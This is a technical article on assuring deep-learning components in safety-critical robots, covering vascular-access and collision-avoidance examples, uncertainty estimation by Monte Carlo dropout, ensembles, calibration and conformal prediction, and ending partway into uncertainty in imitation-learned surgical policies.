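# Testing and uncertainty analysis of deep learning in safety-critical robots, and the model-based engineering that turns the results into assurance evidence

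## Why robots with neural networks are hard to assure

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from adjusting thousands or millions of numerical weights until its outputs fit a set of examples. Robots use these networks mostly for perception, turning a camera image, an ultrasound scan or a set of distance readings into something the rest of the software can act on, such as the outline of a vein or a collision warning. A network used this way is a learned component, meaning a part of the robot's software that nobody wrote line by line. Assurance means showing, with evidence others can check, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long done this for aircraft and car electronics, but their methods rely on assumptions that do not hold for learned components.

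### From sensor to harm in two robots

*Deep Learning Robotic Guidance for Autonomous Vascular Access* (Chen et al., 2020) describes a portable device that inserts a needle into a blood vessel in the arm. Two cameras photograph the arm in near-infrared light, which makes vessels close to the surface visible. A network outlines those vessels and estimates their depth. The software uses this output to build a three-dimensional map, a human operator picks a vessel on the map, and the robot lowers an ultrasound probe onto the skin above it. Another network uses the ultrasound images and Doppler images of blood flow to mark which pixels belong to veins and which to arteries. A conventional controller, with fixed rules and no learned components, then steers the needle to the position computed from those marks.

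An error in the outline therefore misplaces the needle. A needle that passes through the far wall of the vessel can let fluid leak into the tissue, and a punctured artery can bleed heavily. Chen and colleagues tested the imaging and tracking on volunteers, but tested needle insertion only on artificial tissue and anaesthetised rats.

In August 2026 the US medical-device regulator, the FDA (2026), authorized a commercial device of the same general kind, the Aletta, made by the Dutch company Vitestro. It also locates veins with near-infrared light and Doppler ultrasound, then draws blood without an operator's hands. It uses artificial intelligence of an unspecified kind to identify veins and guide the needle, according to CAP TODAY's *Vitestro raises financing to advance Aletta robotic phlebotomy device* (2026).

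The other robot moves between waypoints, to inspect infrastructure or carry goods, and exists only in a two-dimensional simulator. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) uses it as a running example. At each waypoint the robot looks for another moving agent. If it finds one, a small network takes five numbers (the agent's relative distance along two axes, its speed, its heading and its rate of turn) and classifies the agent as on a collision course or not. The controller then either sends the robot on or makes it wait briefly and look again. If the network misses a collision course and the controller sends the robot on, the robot can crash. The paper assumes that crashes cause damage and delay but are not catastrophic, and it requires a probability of at least 0.9 that a journey is collision-free, which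 would be too low for a needle near an artery.

### What ordinary verification needs and does not get

Ordinary verification compares a program with a written specification. A network that separates veins from arteries in images has no such specification, because an engineer who could state the rule in terms of pixel values would program it directly. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, cite the slogan "data is the new specification". Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, explain that the training examples fix the wanted output at selected inputs, and the training procedure fills in everything between them. A gap in the examples can therefore cause a fault in the robot even if every line of code is correct.

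The input space is also too large to test exhaustively. Each frame that enters Chen and colleagues' ultrasound network consists of 512 × 416 × 2 = 425,984 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, the count of possible frames would have more than 128,000 digits, so testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Mathematical proof could in principle cover them all, but Bensalem and colleagues report that formal methods for networks are limited in either the number of neurons or the number of input dimensions that may vary.

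Such methods also prove narrower properties than one would like. The usual one is local robustness, meaning that small changes to a given input leave the output unchanged. This doesn't guarantee that the output is correct, because a network that mistakes an artery for a vein is still locally robust if it makes the same mistake under every small change to the input.

Size is only part of what makes a neural network hard to assure. The collision network, with five inputs and a few dozen nodes, is small enough for tools to analyse. But there is no rule for which combinations of inputs lead to a crash, because that depends on how the other agent then moves. Calinescu and colleagues determine the outcomes by running the simulator and checking whether the two agents collide.

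Here the simulator is the test oracle, meaning whatever determines whether a test passed. The needle robot has a weaker oracle for vessel detection. Chen and colleagues counted a vessel as detected if the network's outline and an expert's had an average Dice score above 0.70 (the score measures overlap, and 1 is a perfect match). But the experts identified only 366 of the 396 vessels that the ultrasound study looked for. The network found 342. Blood appearing in the hub of the needle was the oracle for insertion, a physical and much firmer test.

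Rueß and Burton write that traditional safety engineering assumes a human who can take over, deterministic behaviour that makes testing meaningful, a well-defined operating context, and a complete specification before operation starts. They conclude that the established standards for aircraft and car software do not readily apply to systems that learn. That is fair as a general verdict, but designers can restore some of these assumptions by restricting how the robot is used. For example, the Aletta's authorization covers only adults in outpatient settings, under a supervisor who is trained in drawing blood and oversees at most three devices at once.

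Such restrictions make up the operational design domain, the stated conditions (places, lighting, users, tasks) in which the robot is meant to work. Every test result holds for some domain, even if no one has written it down. Skin tone, vessel diameter, and the thickness and stiffness of the layer under the skin all significantly changed the robot's success rate in Chen and colleagues' artificial tissue, so a success rate measured on one group of arms may not hold for another.

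### What accuracy leaves out

A confusion matrix counts, for each true class, how often the network predicted each class. The counts below combine the two parts of Calinescu and colleagues' matrix and cover 49,000 simulated test cases.

| True situation | Network output: collision course | Network output: no collision course | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | 5,088 | 533 | 5,621 |
| No collision course | 9,713 | 33,666 | 43,379 |

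The network is right in 79.1% of these cases. A program that always answered "no collision" would be right in 88.5% of them, but would miss all 5,621 collision courses. Which program scores higher depends on the mix of cases. Collision courses make up 11.5% of the test set, but 25% of encounters in the description of the journey. At 25%, the network would be right in about 81% of cases and the other program in 75%.

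Neither score gives the crash rate, because that depends on what the controller does next. If the controller holds the robot after every warning, the 533 missed cases can end in a crash, while the 9,713 false alarms only delay the robot. If the controller always proceeds, the network's output has no effect. Controllers between these extremes trade safety against journey time, and Calinescu and colleagues' method searches for the best trade-offs.

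The needle robot's classification errors differ in the harm they could cause. Among the vessels that the ultrasound network detected, it labelled 15 of 119 arteries as veins and 17 of 223 veins as arteries, for an accuracy of 90.6%. A vein mistaken for an artery is a missed insertion site, but an artery mistaken for a vein could be punctured. Chen and colleagues set the classification threshold to maximise the F1 score, which balances missed arteries against false ones but doesn't account for the harm of a puncture. Whether any of the 15 mistakes would have hurt someone depends on which vessel the operator had picked. These counts also exclude the 54 vessels that the network never detected.

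The same is true of position errors. When volunteers moved their arms, the robot's average tracking error under ultrasound was about 1 mm. A needle aimed at the middle of a 3 mm vein can miss by that much and still land inside, but it would land outside a child's vessel, which is typically under 1 mm across. Yet the robot succeeded at the first attempt in 87.1% of 31 trials on rats, whose tail veins averaged 0.75 mm. The rats were anaesthetised and lay still, so the tracking error measured on moving arms did not predict the robot's accuracy in rats well.

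Even perfect perception would not be enough to assure a blood-drawing robot. *Ultrasound-Guided Robotic Blood Drawing and In Vivo Studies on Submillimetre Vessels* (2025) notes, citing earlier work, that inserting the needle accurately may be harder than finding the vein.

Clinical trials avoid the problem by measuring the outcome directly. In a trial that enrolled 1,633 patients, the Aletta drew blood at the first stick in 94.5% of cases, and 0.6% of patients had adverse events, all mild, according to its maker, Vitestro (2026). Giesen and colleagues (2026) published the trial in a peer-reviewed journal as *Performance, Safety, and Patient Experience of an Autonomous Robotic Phlebotomy Device*. These results are far better evidence about patient outcomes than any accuracy score. But the success rate counts only patients in whom the device found a suitable vein. The device makes no attempt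 when it finds none, so a more cautious perception stage could raise the rate by turning more patients away. A trial of the whole device also gives little indication of which component caused the remaining failures or how a retrained network would perform.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and a disagreement about the words

Bensalem and colleagues define a network's error over its intended use as a weighted sum:

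$$G = \sum_x \mathbf{1}[N(x) \neq f(x)] \cdot O(x)$$

Here N(x) is the network's answer to input x, f(x) is the correct answer, and O(x) is the probability that x occurs in operation. The bracket is 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right, so G is the probability of failure on a randomly chosen input. One difficulty is that engineers rarely know O. Another is that G counts every mistake equally, however much harm it does.

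G has three parts. Estimation error is the distance between this network and the best one with the same architecture. Approximation error is the distance between that best network and the best classifier of any kind. The rest is the Bayes error, which exists because the same input can have more than one correct label. Estimation and approximation error both count as epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty from a lack of knowledge. Better training, for instance on more or better data, can reduce the estimation error, but only a different architecture can reduce the approximation error. The Bayes error comes from aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise or ambiguity in the data that more examples of the same sort would not remove, though a new sensor might. When Chen and colleagues added Doppler images to plain ultrasound, the accuracy of telling arteries from veins rose from 84.3% to 90.6%,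 but the network also detected more vessels, so the comparison is not clean.

Calinescu and colleagues use the words differently, calling all the errors of a deployed network aleatory because the network does not learn during operation and so cannot reduce them. The disagreement is mostly about whose point of view to take. A controller at a waypoint cannot change its network, so a fixed error rate is a sensible description of its situation, but a team deciding whether to collect more data needs to know which errors the data would remove. The fixed-rate view also makes it easy to forget that the rates came from one test set and describe only the conditions sampled there.

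### Working backwards from the robot, and the two meanings of "model"

Rueß and Burton propose replacing accuracy as the requirement for a perception network with one derived from the rest of the robot. They start with the set S of safe situations and work backwards through the controller to find every perception output for which it chooses an action that keeps the robot inside S. The network must produce one of those outputs whenever the robot starts from a safe situation. In their notation, for a safe input x, perception(x) must lie in wp(controller)(S), where wp stands for "weakest precondition", the least demanding condition that guarantees the result.

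If a collision controller waits after every warning, false warnings are safe, but the network must detect every real collision course. A network with 533 misses cannot meet that requirement, so the requirement has to be stated as a probability.

The derivation also requires a description of the controller and its surroundings that is precise enough to calculate with. Engineers can supply one through model-based engineering, in which they write an explicit, analysable description of the robot and derive analyses, tests or program code from it. Calinescu and colleagues use a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. At a waypoint, the robot is looking for the other agent, has detected it, is deciding whether to wait, is clear to travel, or has finished. The other agent is nearby with probability 0.8. Software can use this description to compute the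 probability of a collision-free journey, a technique called probabilistic model checking.

People in machine learning also call a trained network a "model", so "system model" and "network" are safer names for the two. A system model is short enough for an engineer to read and dispute. Someone who knows the building can object that 0.8 is too low, or that two other agents may be present. Nobody can object in this way to a single weight in a network. A network's errors are wrong answers to particular inputs, whereas a system model can contain no calculation errors and still leave out something that matters.

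### How the pieces depend on one another

Calinescu and colleagues mention an outdoor vision system that is trained in summer and then used in snow. If an inspection robot relied on such a system, the confusion matrix from its summer tests would no longer apply. An estimate of the network's uncertainty might reveal the change, but it might not, since a network can assign high confidence to wrong outputs for scenes unlike its training data. The system model would still use error probabilities from the summer tests, so it would keep producing a reassuring figure that was calculated correctly from inaccurate inputs. A runtime monitor, software that checks the robot during operation and can trigger a safe response, could stop the robot at this point, provided that someone has tested the monitor on snow as well.

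An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has to make these dependencies explicit. For this robot, it would have to list summer as a condition of every figure it cites and include evidence that the monitor detects when summer is over.

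## Measuring the uncertainty of a perception network

A network that classifies images usually ends with a softmax, a formula that turns one raw score per class into positive numbers that add up to 1. If $a_c$ is the raw score of class c, its softmax value is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{a_c}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

Engineers often read a network's highest class probability as its confidence, but this value tends to be too high. Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, trace the problem to the training labels, which give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Training on such labels pushes the outputs towards 0 or 1, even for ambiguous images.

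The values also depend on one set of weights. Other sets could have fitted the training images about as well, and they might give different answers on an unfamiliar image, such as a snowy scene shown to a network trained on summer images. Most methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty therefore run several versions of the network on the same image and measure how much the outputs differ.

### Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo dropout

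A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. Engineers choose a starting distribution, and the training data D turn it into a posterior, p(w | D), which favours the sets of weights w that fit the data. The prediction for an image x averages over all of them:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a network of practical size. Variational inference, a common workaround, searches a simpler family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior.

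Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar approximation from an ordinary network. Dropout began as a training technique that disables a random selection of units at each step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally switch it off after training. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani argued in 2016 that training with dropout, plus a penalty on large weights, already amounts to approximate variational inference. Leaving dropout on during operation then draws random sets of weights from the approximate posterior. The robot's software runs the same image through the network T times, with different units disabled each time, and averages the outputs:

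$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, w_t)$$

The average of the outputs from T passes is the prediction, and their spread is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Lu, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Uncertainty and Robustness of the Laptop Refurbishing Software*, used 20 passes. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, tried 5 to 20 and found the number had only a minor effect.

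The share of units to disable and their place in the network matter more. The engineer chooses both, so the size of the spread has no fixed meaning until it has been compared with actual errors. The theory also assumes a network trained with dropout. Lu and colleagues added dropout layers to already trained networks, which is convenient but weakens the Bayesian justification. Müller and colleagues retrained their networks with the random layers active, because with little retraining the networks tolerated drop rates of only about 1%.

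### Dropping blocks instead of single units

Most vision networks are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image. Neighbouring values in such a network carry much the same information, so disabling isolated values removes little information. *Monte Carlo DropBlock for Modelling Uncertainty in Object Detection* (Deepshikha, Srijith and colleagues, 2021) presents MC-DropBlock, which disables whole squares of values instead. On each pass, it picks random positions in a layer, sets a square around each to zero, and scales up the remaining values to compensate. Squares of 7 × 7 with a drop probability of 0.1 gave the best accuracy. The squares had to go near the end of the network because dropping them in early layers significantly reduced performance.

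To test the method on unfamiliar objects, Deepshikha and colleagues trained detectors on a dataset with 20 object classes and ran them on COCO, a larger set of everyday photographs with many more classes. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, averaged 0.31 for a plain YOLOv5 detector, 0.35 with Monte Carlo dropout and 0.39 with MC-DropBlock. They count the highest entropy as the best result. But COCO also contains all 20 familiar classes, and a method that raised entropy on every image would also do well on this test.

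They also show a photograph in which the plain detector and the dropout version mistake a loaf of bread for a sheep, while the MC-DropBlock version does not. Müller and colleagues saw fewer false detections as well, but they attribute this to a more cautious detector, which also missed some real cars in bad weather. For a robot that must not hit anything, that could be a bad exchange. In two of their three detectors, dropping blocks anywhere except the last layer of the main feature extractor severely damaged accuracy. (Dropout and MC-DropBlock have another use, which is to create deliberately faulty networks for judging a set of tests, as Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *UAMTERS*, do.)

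### Ensembles and the cost of many passes

Engineers can measure uncertainty without dropout by using a deep ensemble. They train several copies of the network from different random starting weights, run all of them on each image and compare the outputs. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed the method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). They also used a training criterion that rewards accurate probabilities, and slightly altered training images to smooth the outputs. Their ensembles clearly outperformed Monte Carlo dropout on unfamiliar data, according to the review of earlier work in *VOLTA* (2026).

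That result does not hold in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), which compares the two methods on networks that predict the results of simulated crashes of a car's bumper beam. The ensemble of ten networks made better predictions, but its uncertainty bands contained the true value less than half as often as they should have. Monte Carlo dropout with learned drop rates achieved full coverage and took a tenth as much computation to train. The task had only two design variables, and the ten networks converged on very similar solutions, so the ensemble may do better on more complex problems. However, no ensemble can reveal an error that all its networks share, because the spread of their predictions stays small.

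Time and memory often limit which methods a robot can use. *GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) measured both on a detector for street scenes. A single pass through the decoder, the later part of the network, took 10.7 milliseconds. Five dropout passes took 18.4 milliseconds because a graphics processor ran them in parallel. Five ensemble members, run one after another to save memory, took 53.4 milliseconds. The ensemble also needed 89 million weights, compared with 43 million for a single network, even though its members shared the earlier part of the network. Five fully separate networks would need about 216 million.

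These times were measured on a workstation graphics card and exclude the earlier part of the network, which ran only once per image. On a small onboard computer that cannot run passes in parallel, the total time is proportional to the number of passes. If one pass takes 50 milliseconds, twenty take a second. That delay is acceptable when the robot is looking at a laptop on a table, but not when it is inserting a needle into an arm that moves.

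Yang and colleagues reduce the computation by having the decoder produce five independent sets of detections in one pass. This takes 18.4 milliseconds and increases the number of weights by 0.7%, but it works only for the type of transformer detector they studied.

### Five numbers from many passes

An object detector returns a list of objects, each with class probabilities and a bounding box, a rectangle that marks where the object is. The list can differ from pass to pass, so the software first has to work out which boxes belong to the same object. Lu and colleagues group overlapping boxes with a clustering algorithm and then compute five metrics for each group. (Networks that choose the robot's actions need different measures.)

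Suppose that K of the T passes found the object. Let $p_k(c)$ be the probability of class c in pass k, and $\bar p(c)$ its average over the K passes. Three metrics describe uncertainty about the class:

$$\text{Variation ratio} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of passes that chose the most frequent class}}{K}$$

$$\text{Shannon entropy} = -\sum_c \bar p(c)\,\ln \bar p(c)$$

$$\text{Mutual information} = \text{Shannon entropy} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(-\sum_c p_k(c)\,\ln p_k(c)\Big)$$

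Shannon entropy measures how uncertain the average prediction is. Mutual information is this entropy minus the average entropy of the individual passes. It therefore measures only the uncertainty that comes from differences between passes, and is used as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Two more metrics describe uncertainty about the box, whose edges lie at $x_1$, $x_2$, $y_1$ and $y_2$:

$$\text{Total variance} = \sum_{v \in \{x_1, x_2, y_1, y_2\}} \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(v_k - \bar v)^2$$

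$$\text{Predictive surface} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{\text{corners}} \text{area of the convex hull of that corner's } K \text{ positions}$$

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all, like a rubber band stretched around pins.

In an invented example, a network processes a photograph of a laptop and detects the same object in all ten passes. The object may be a sticker, a manufacturer's logo or background. Seven passes give these classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the other three give 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. The variation ratio is 1 − 7/10 = 0.3. The average probabilities are 0.645, 0.305 and 0.05, which gives a Shannon entropy of 0.79 (the maximum for three classes is ln 3, or about 1.10). Each pass has an entropy of 0.39, so the mutual information is 0.79 − 0.39 = 0.40.

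The box stays the same size in all ten passes but moves. In eight passes it is 3 pixels left or right of its average position and 3 pixels above or below it, with two passes for each of the four combinations. In the other two passes it is at the average position. Each edge has a variance of (8 × 3²)/9 = 8, so the total variance is 32 square pixels. The positions of each corner span a square 6 pixels wide, so the predictive surface is 36 square pixels.

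If all ten passes give another object the probabilities 0.645, 0.305 and 0.05, the Shannon entropy is again 0.79, but the variation ratio and the mutual information are both zero. Every version of the network gives the same ambiguous prediction, which points to aleatoric uncertainty. A closer photograph might resolve it, whereas the uncertainty in the first example is a reason to collect more training images.

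The predictive surface is zero if only the left edge of a box moves between passes, however far it moves, because all the positions of each corner then lie on a line. A more serious problem is that all five metrics leave out the passes that did not detect the object. If 3 passes out of 20 detect a sticker, with the same class and box each time, every metric is zero and the detection looks certain. An object that no pass detects has no uncertainty value. Yang and colleagues partly account for missed detections by multiplying an object's confidence by the share of detection sets that contain it, so an object found in one set out of five keeps a fifth of its confidence.

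### Calibration

A network is well calibrated if its answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. To compute it, engineers sort N predictions into M bins by confidence, compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin, and take a weighted average of the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

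Suppose a perception network makes 100 detections, which fall into two confidence bins. The first bin has 60 detections with an average confidence of 0.95, and 51 are correct, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10. The second has 40 detections with an average confidence of 0.70, and 30 are correct, so the gap is 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05. The expected calibration error weights each gap by its bin's share of the detections, which gives 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

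Temperature scaling, the simplest correction, divides every raw score by a constant τ before the softmax. For raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, setting τ = 2 lowers the top class's probability from 0.94 to 0.74. Engineers choose τ using labelled images kept out of training. The scaling preserves the order of the classes, so accuracy doesn't change. For 3D object detection, *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) includes a version for positions that divides each predicted variance by a constant.

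Temperature scaling applies the same constant to every image, familiar or unfamiliar, so a constant fitted in clear weather may be wrong in fog. Yang and colleagues trained their detector on clear street scenes and tested it both on clear scenes and with simulated fog. In fog, the calibration error rose from 11.8% to 17.1% for a single pass, from 10.9% to 14.6% for Monte Carlo dropout, and from 9.8% to 12.1% for the ensemble. The ensemble was the best calibrated in both conditions, but its error in fog was slightly higher than that of a single pass in clear weather.

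Well-calibrated confidence is not necessarily useful. If the collision network of Calinescu and colleagues gave every answer a confidence of 0.791, its accuracy on the test set, its calibration error on that set would be zero, but the confidence would not show which answers the controller should distrust. Calibration error also leaves out the objects that a detector misses.

Müller and colleagues therefore also measure how well the uncertainty ranks detections. They discard the most uncertain detections first and plot the accuracy of the rest. The area under this curve is large if the wrong detections are discarded early. On a YOLOv8 detector, it was 0.668 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.778 for their own method, which skips whole groups of layers at random. The calibration error fell from 0.060 to 0.035, but accuracy also fell slightly. The comparison is not quite even because the two versions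 used different confidence cut-offs for keeping detections, and they acknowledge that such cut-offs affect the scores.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers, sized so that it contains the correct one at a stated rate. It works with any network and does not require well-calibrated softmax values.

Engineers first collect n labelled images that played no part in training. For each one they compute a score that is high when the network did badly, for example 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct class. They pick an error rate α that they can accept and sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold q is the score at position

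$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 images and α = 0.1, it is the 90th smallest score. For a new image, the prediction set C(x) contains every class whose score would be at most q. If q is 0.8, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.2. For the average probabilities in the laptop example (0.645, 0.305 and 0.05), the set would be {sticker, logo}, and a careful robot would not start scraping.

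The guarantee is

$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The guarantee assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the n calibration images and the new one are equally likely to appear in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores, so it is among the k smallest with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

This coverage is an average over all images, so it can hide poor coverage of one class. If the prediction sets for Chen and colleagues' ultrasound images contained the right answer for 215 of the 223 detected veins but only 93 of the 119 arteries, overall coverage would still be 90%, even though the sets would be wrong for more than a fifth of the arteries. A separate threshold for each class would fix this, if there are enough labelled arteries to set theirs.

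Exchangeability is hard to defend for images collected along a robot's path. Successive camera frames show nearly the same scene, so errors come in runs. A 90% guarantee over many journeys still allows the robot to be wrong continuously for a minute on one of them. Conditions also drift as the light changes or the lens gets dirty, so frames from the start of a shift may not represent those from its end. If the robot moves closer whenever a prediction set is large, its earlier outputs also determine which images it sees next.

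One remedy is to treat each journey as one calibration sample. Engineers take the worst score from each calibration journey and set the threshold from these scores. The guarantee then covers every frame of a new journey at once, provided that the journeys are exchangeable. This takes much more data, because a 90% guarantee needs at least 9 journeys and a 99% guarantee at least 99. A threshold based on worst cases can also make the sets too large to be useful.

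### The sticker detectors

Lu and colleagues applied Monte Carlo dropout to sticker detection for robots that the Danish Technological Institute develops to refurbish used laptops. The robots must find and remove stickers, and a wrong detection can lead them to damage the casing or leave part of a sticker behind. The institute had trained six detectors: two versions of Faster R-CNN, two of RetinaNet, SSD300, and SSDLite.

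The study used 150 of the institute's photographs, 150 images generated by DALL-E 3 and 150 by Stable Diffusion 3. Lu and colleagues also made ten adversarial versions of every image, with small changes computed to make a detector fail. They ran each detector at nine dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.5. They measured accuracy as mean average precision (mAP), which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects and makes fewer false detections.

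Both versions of Faster R-CNN and both versions of RetinaNet scored close to 1 on the institute's photographs. These photographs mostly show Lenovo laptops in clean, controlled conditions, so the scores are weak evidence of how the networks would perform in a busy workshop. All four did worse on the generated images, where the second version of Faster R-CNN was the most accurate.

A different network, the second version of RetinaNet, did best on the uncertainty metrics. It had the lowest mutual information, total variance and predictive surface on all three sets of images, and the lowest or joint lowest entropy. The variation ratio was of little use because it stayed below 0.015 for every detector, as each detector nearly always gave the same class to an object once it had found it.

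The two robustness scores also favoured different detectors. The first takes a detector's average accuracy on an image and its ten altered versions and subtracts the average change in accuracy. The second version of Faster R-CNN scored best on this overall. The other score does the same for uncertainty, rewarding values that are low and stay low under attack, and the second version of RetinaNet scored best. This uncertainty score is a questionable measure of robustness because a detector's uncertainty should rise when an attack makes it fail, and the score penalises that rise.

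The measures did not agree on the best detector, although SSDLite was at or near the bottom on most of them. They conflicted most on the Stable Diffusion images. At dropout rates below 0.2, the two versions of RetinaNet had the lowest uncertainty of the six detectors, as measured by entropy and mutual information, but they were also the least accurate.

### Does high uncertainty mark wrong outputs?

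Comparing different networks is a hard test because their designs and the positions of their dropout layers differ. A robot has one network, and the uncertainty measure has to identify which of that network's outputs to distrust. Lu and colleagues computed the rank correlation between accuracy and uncertainty for each detector. A value of −1 means accuracy always falls as uncertainty rises, and 0 means no relation.

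| Detector | Shannon entropy | Mutual information | Total variance | Predictive surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | −0.312 | −0.277 | −0.476 | −0.461 |
| Faster R-CNN, version 2 | −0.408 | −0.357 | −0.365 | −0.334 |
| RetinaNet | −0.161 | −0.107 | −0.328 | −0.329 |
| RetinaNet, version 2 | −0.209 | −0.065 | −0.316 | −0.295 |
| SSD300 | −0.530 | −0.455 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| SSDLite | −0.510 | −0.070 | −0.269 | −0.174 |

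All of these correlations except those for the two box metrics on SSD300 are statistically significant, but none is strong. The variation ratio had no significant correlation with accuracy for any detector. The correlations may make the method look better than it is, because they pool all nine dropout rates. Raising the rate made the two SSD networks less accurate and more uncertain, which produces a correlation even if the uncertainty does not identify the difficult images at any given rate. The correlations also concern whole images, so they don't show whether a particular wrong box had high uncertainty.

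For factory inspection, *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026) cites earlier studies in which dropout uncertainty correlated with misclassifications, so people could check the uncertain cases. It also warns that images of defects are scarce, and that classifiers give confident wrong answers for defect types missing from the training data. This matters because inspection robots are used largely to find such defects.

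Müller and colleagues tested detectors trained on ordinary photographs against six kinds of increasingly unusual image. These are the results for a Faster R-CNN detector with Monte Carlo dropout, using a stricter version of mAP than Lu and colleagues did:

| Images | Accuracy (mAP) | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.270 | 0.796 |
| Bad weather | 0.168 | 1.101 |
| Paintings | 0.148 | 1.289 |
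| Handmade objects | 0.102 | 1.505 |
| Cartoons | 0.090 | 1.374 |
| Tattoos | 0.064 | 1.569 |
| Sketches | 0.059 | 1.310 |

For this detector, entropy rises clearly as soon as the images become unusual, so it works as a general warning. It is a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost, since the detector was least accurate on sketches but had lower entropy there than on handmade objects. The other two detectors gave much less warning. One of them, RT-DETR, fell in accuracy by about 69% on tattoos, while its entropy rose only marginally. These two use a different entropy formula, so the sizes of the increases are not directly comparable, but Müller and colleagues also suspect that the networks themselves are overconfident. Few robots will have to recognise cars in tattoos, but these results do not suggest that an engineer can rely on entropy as a warning without testing it on the network in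 question.

High uncertainty is some evidence of an error, but low uncertainty is much weaker evidence that the output is right. Aravantinos and Schlicht propose treating an uncertainty estimate like any other fault detector. They first list the specific faults that matter, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a car, because "wrong output" is too broad to be useful for safety. They then measure the proportion of those faults that the detector catches, which the car-safety standard ISO 26262 calls diagnostic coverage.

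The target for an uncertainty estimate has to come from how the estimate will be used. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a factory that sends doubtful products to a human inspector and wants fewer than 1 in 10,000 products to leave the plant with a defect. Showing this with 95% confidence requires checking about 30,000 randomly chosen outgoing products and finding no defects.

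For the blood-drawing robot, the fault to count is labelling an artery as a vein. Chen and colleagues' study had 15 such mistakes. If an uncertainty threshold had flagged 12 of them, the diagnostic coverage would be 80%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval would be about 52% to 96%.

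## Uncertainty in networks that choose the robot's actions

Some robots have a network, called a policy, that chooses their movements. It takes camera images and the positions of the robot's joints and outputs the next few movements. These outputs are harder to check than those of a perception network, which engineers can compare with a label such as "vein" or "artery". Engineers often train a policy by imitation learning, which means recording an expert doing the task many times and training the network to reproduce the expert's movements.

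### Many good actions, and errors that build up

The movement recorded in a demonstration is rarely the only good one. If half of the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a well-trained policy can produce either route. Several runs on the same image then give a large spread even though both routes are fine, and the average of the two routes hits the obstacle.

Whether an error counts as a failure can also depend on whether a person is helping the robot. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) describes a robot that follows and grips the thread while a surgeon sews artificial tissue. In tests without a surgeon, a run succeeded only if the gripper touched the thread with millimetre precision. With a surgeon present, errors of a few millimetres hardly mattered, because the surgeon nudged the thread into place.

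Mistakes also build up over a task. A wrong movement changes what the camera sees next, whereas a wrong label on one image does not affect the next image. The movement may also take the arm to a position that no demonstration covered, where further mistakes are more likely. Suppose a policy has a 0.001 probability of going wrong at each step of a 100-step task. If it always recovers at once, the expected number of bad steps is 0.1. If it never recovers, every step after the first mistake is also bad, and the expected number is about 5.

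Soft material makes this worse because it changes shape as the robot pulls on it. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) reports that a real two-armed robot made misaligned or incomplete cuts when it carried out a fixed number of planned steps before looking again. On needle-handling tasks, the best method completed 60% of runs.

### A suturing policy that can hand control back

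In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a policy entirely in a simulator to insert a needle into a suturing pad. The expert demonstrations came from a program that could read the true positions of the needle and the entry point. It produced about 100 demonstrations for training and 33 for validation.

They used a diffusion policy, which can learn both routes past an obstacle instead of their average. During training, engineers add random noise to the recorded movements, and the network learns to predict that noise. In operation, the software starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in 100 rounds:

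$$a_{k-1} = c\,\big(a_k - \gamma\,\epsilon_\theta(o, a_k, k) + z\big)$$

Here $a_k$ is the noisy movement sequence with k rounds left, o is the observation (the camera image and the position of the arm), $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise, c and γ are scaling factors, and z is a little fresh noise. Each finished sequence covers eight steps, and the robot carries out four of them before computing a new sequence.

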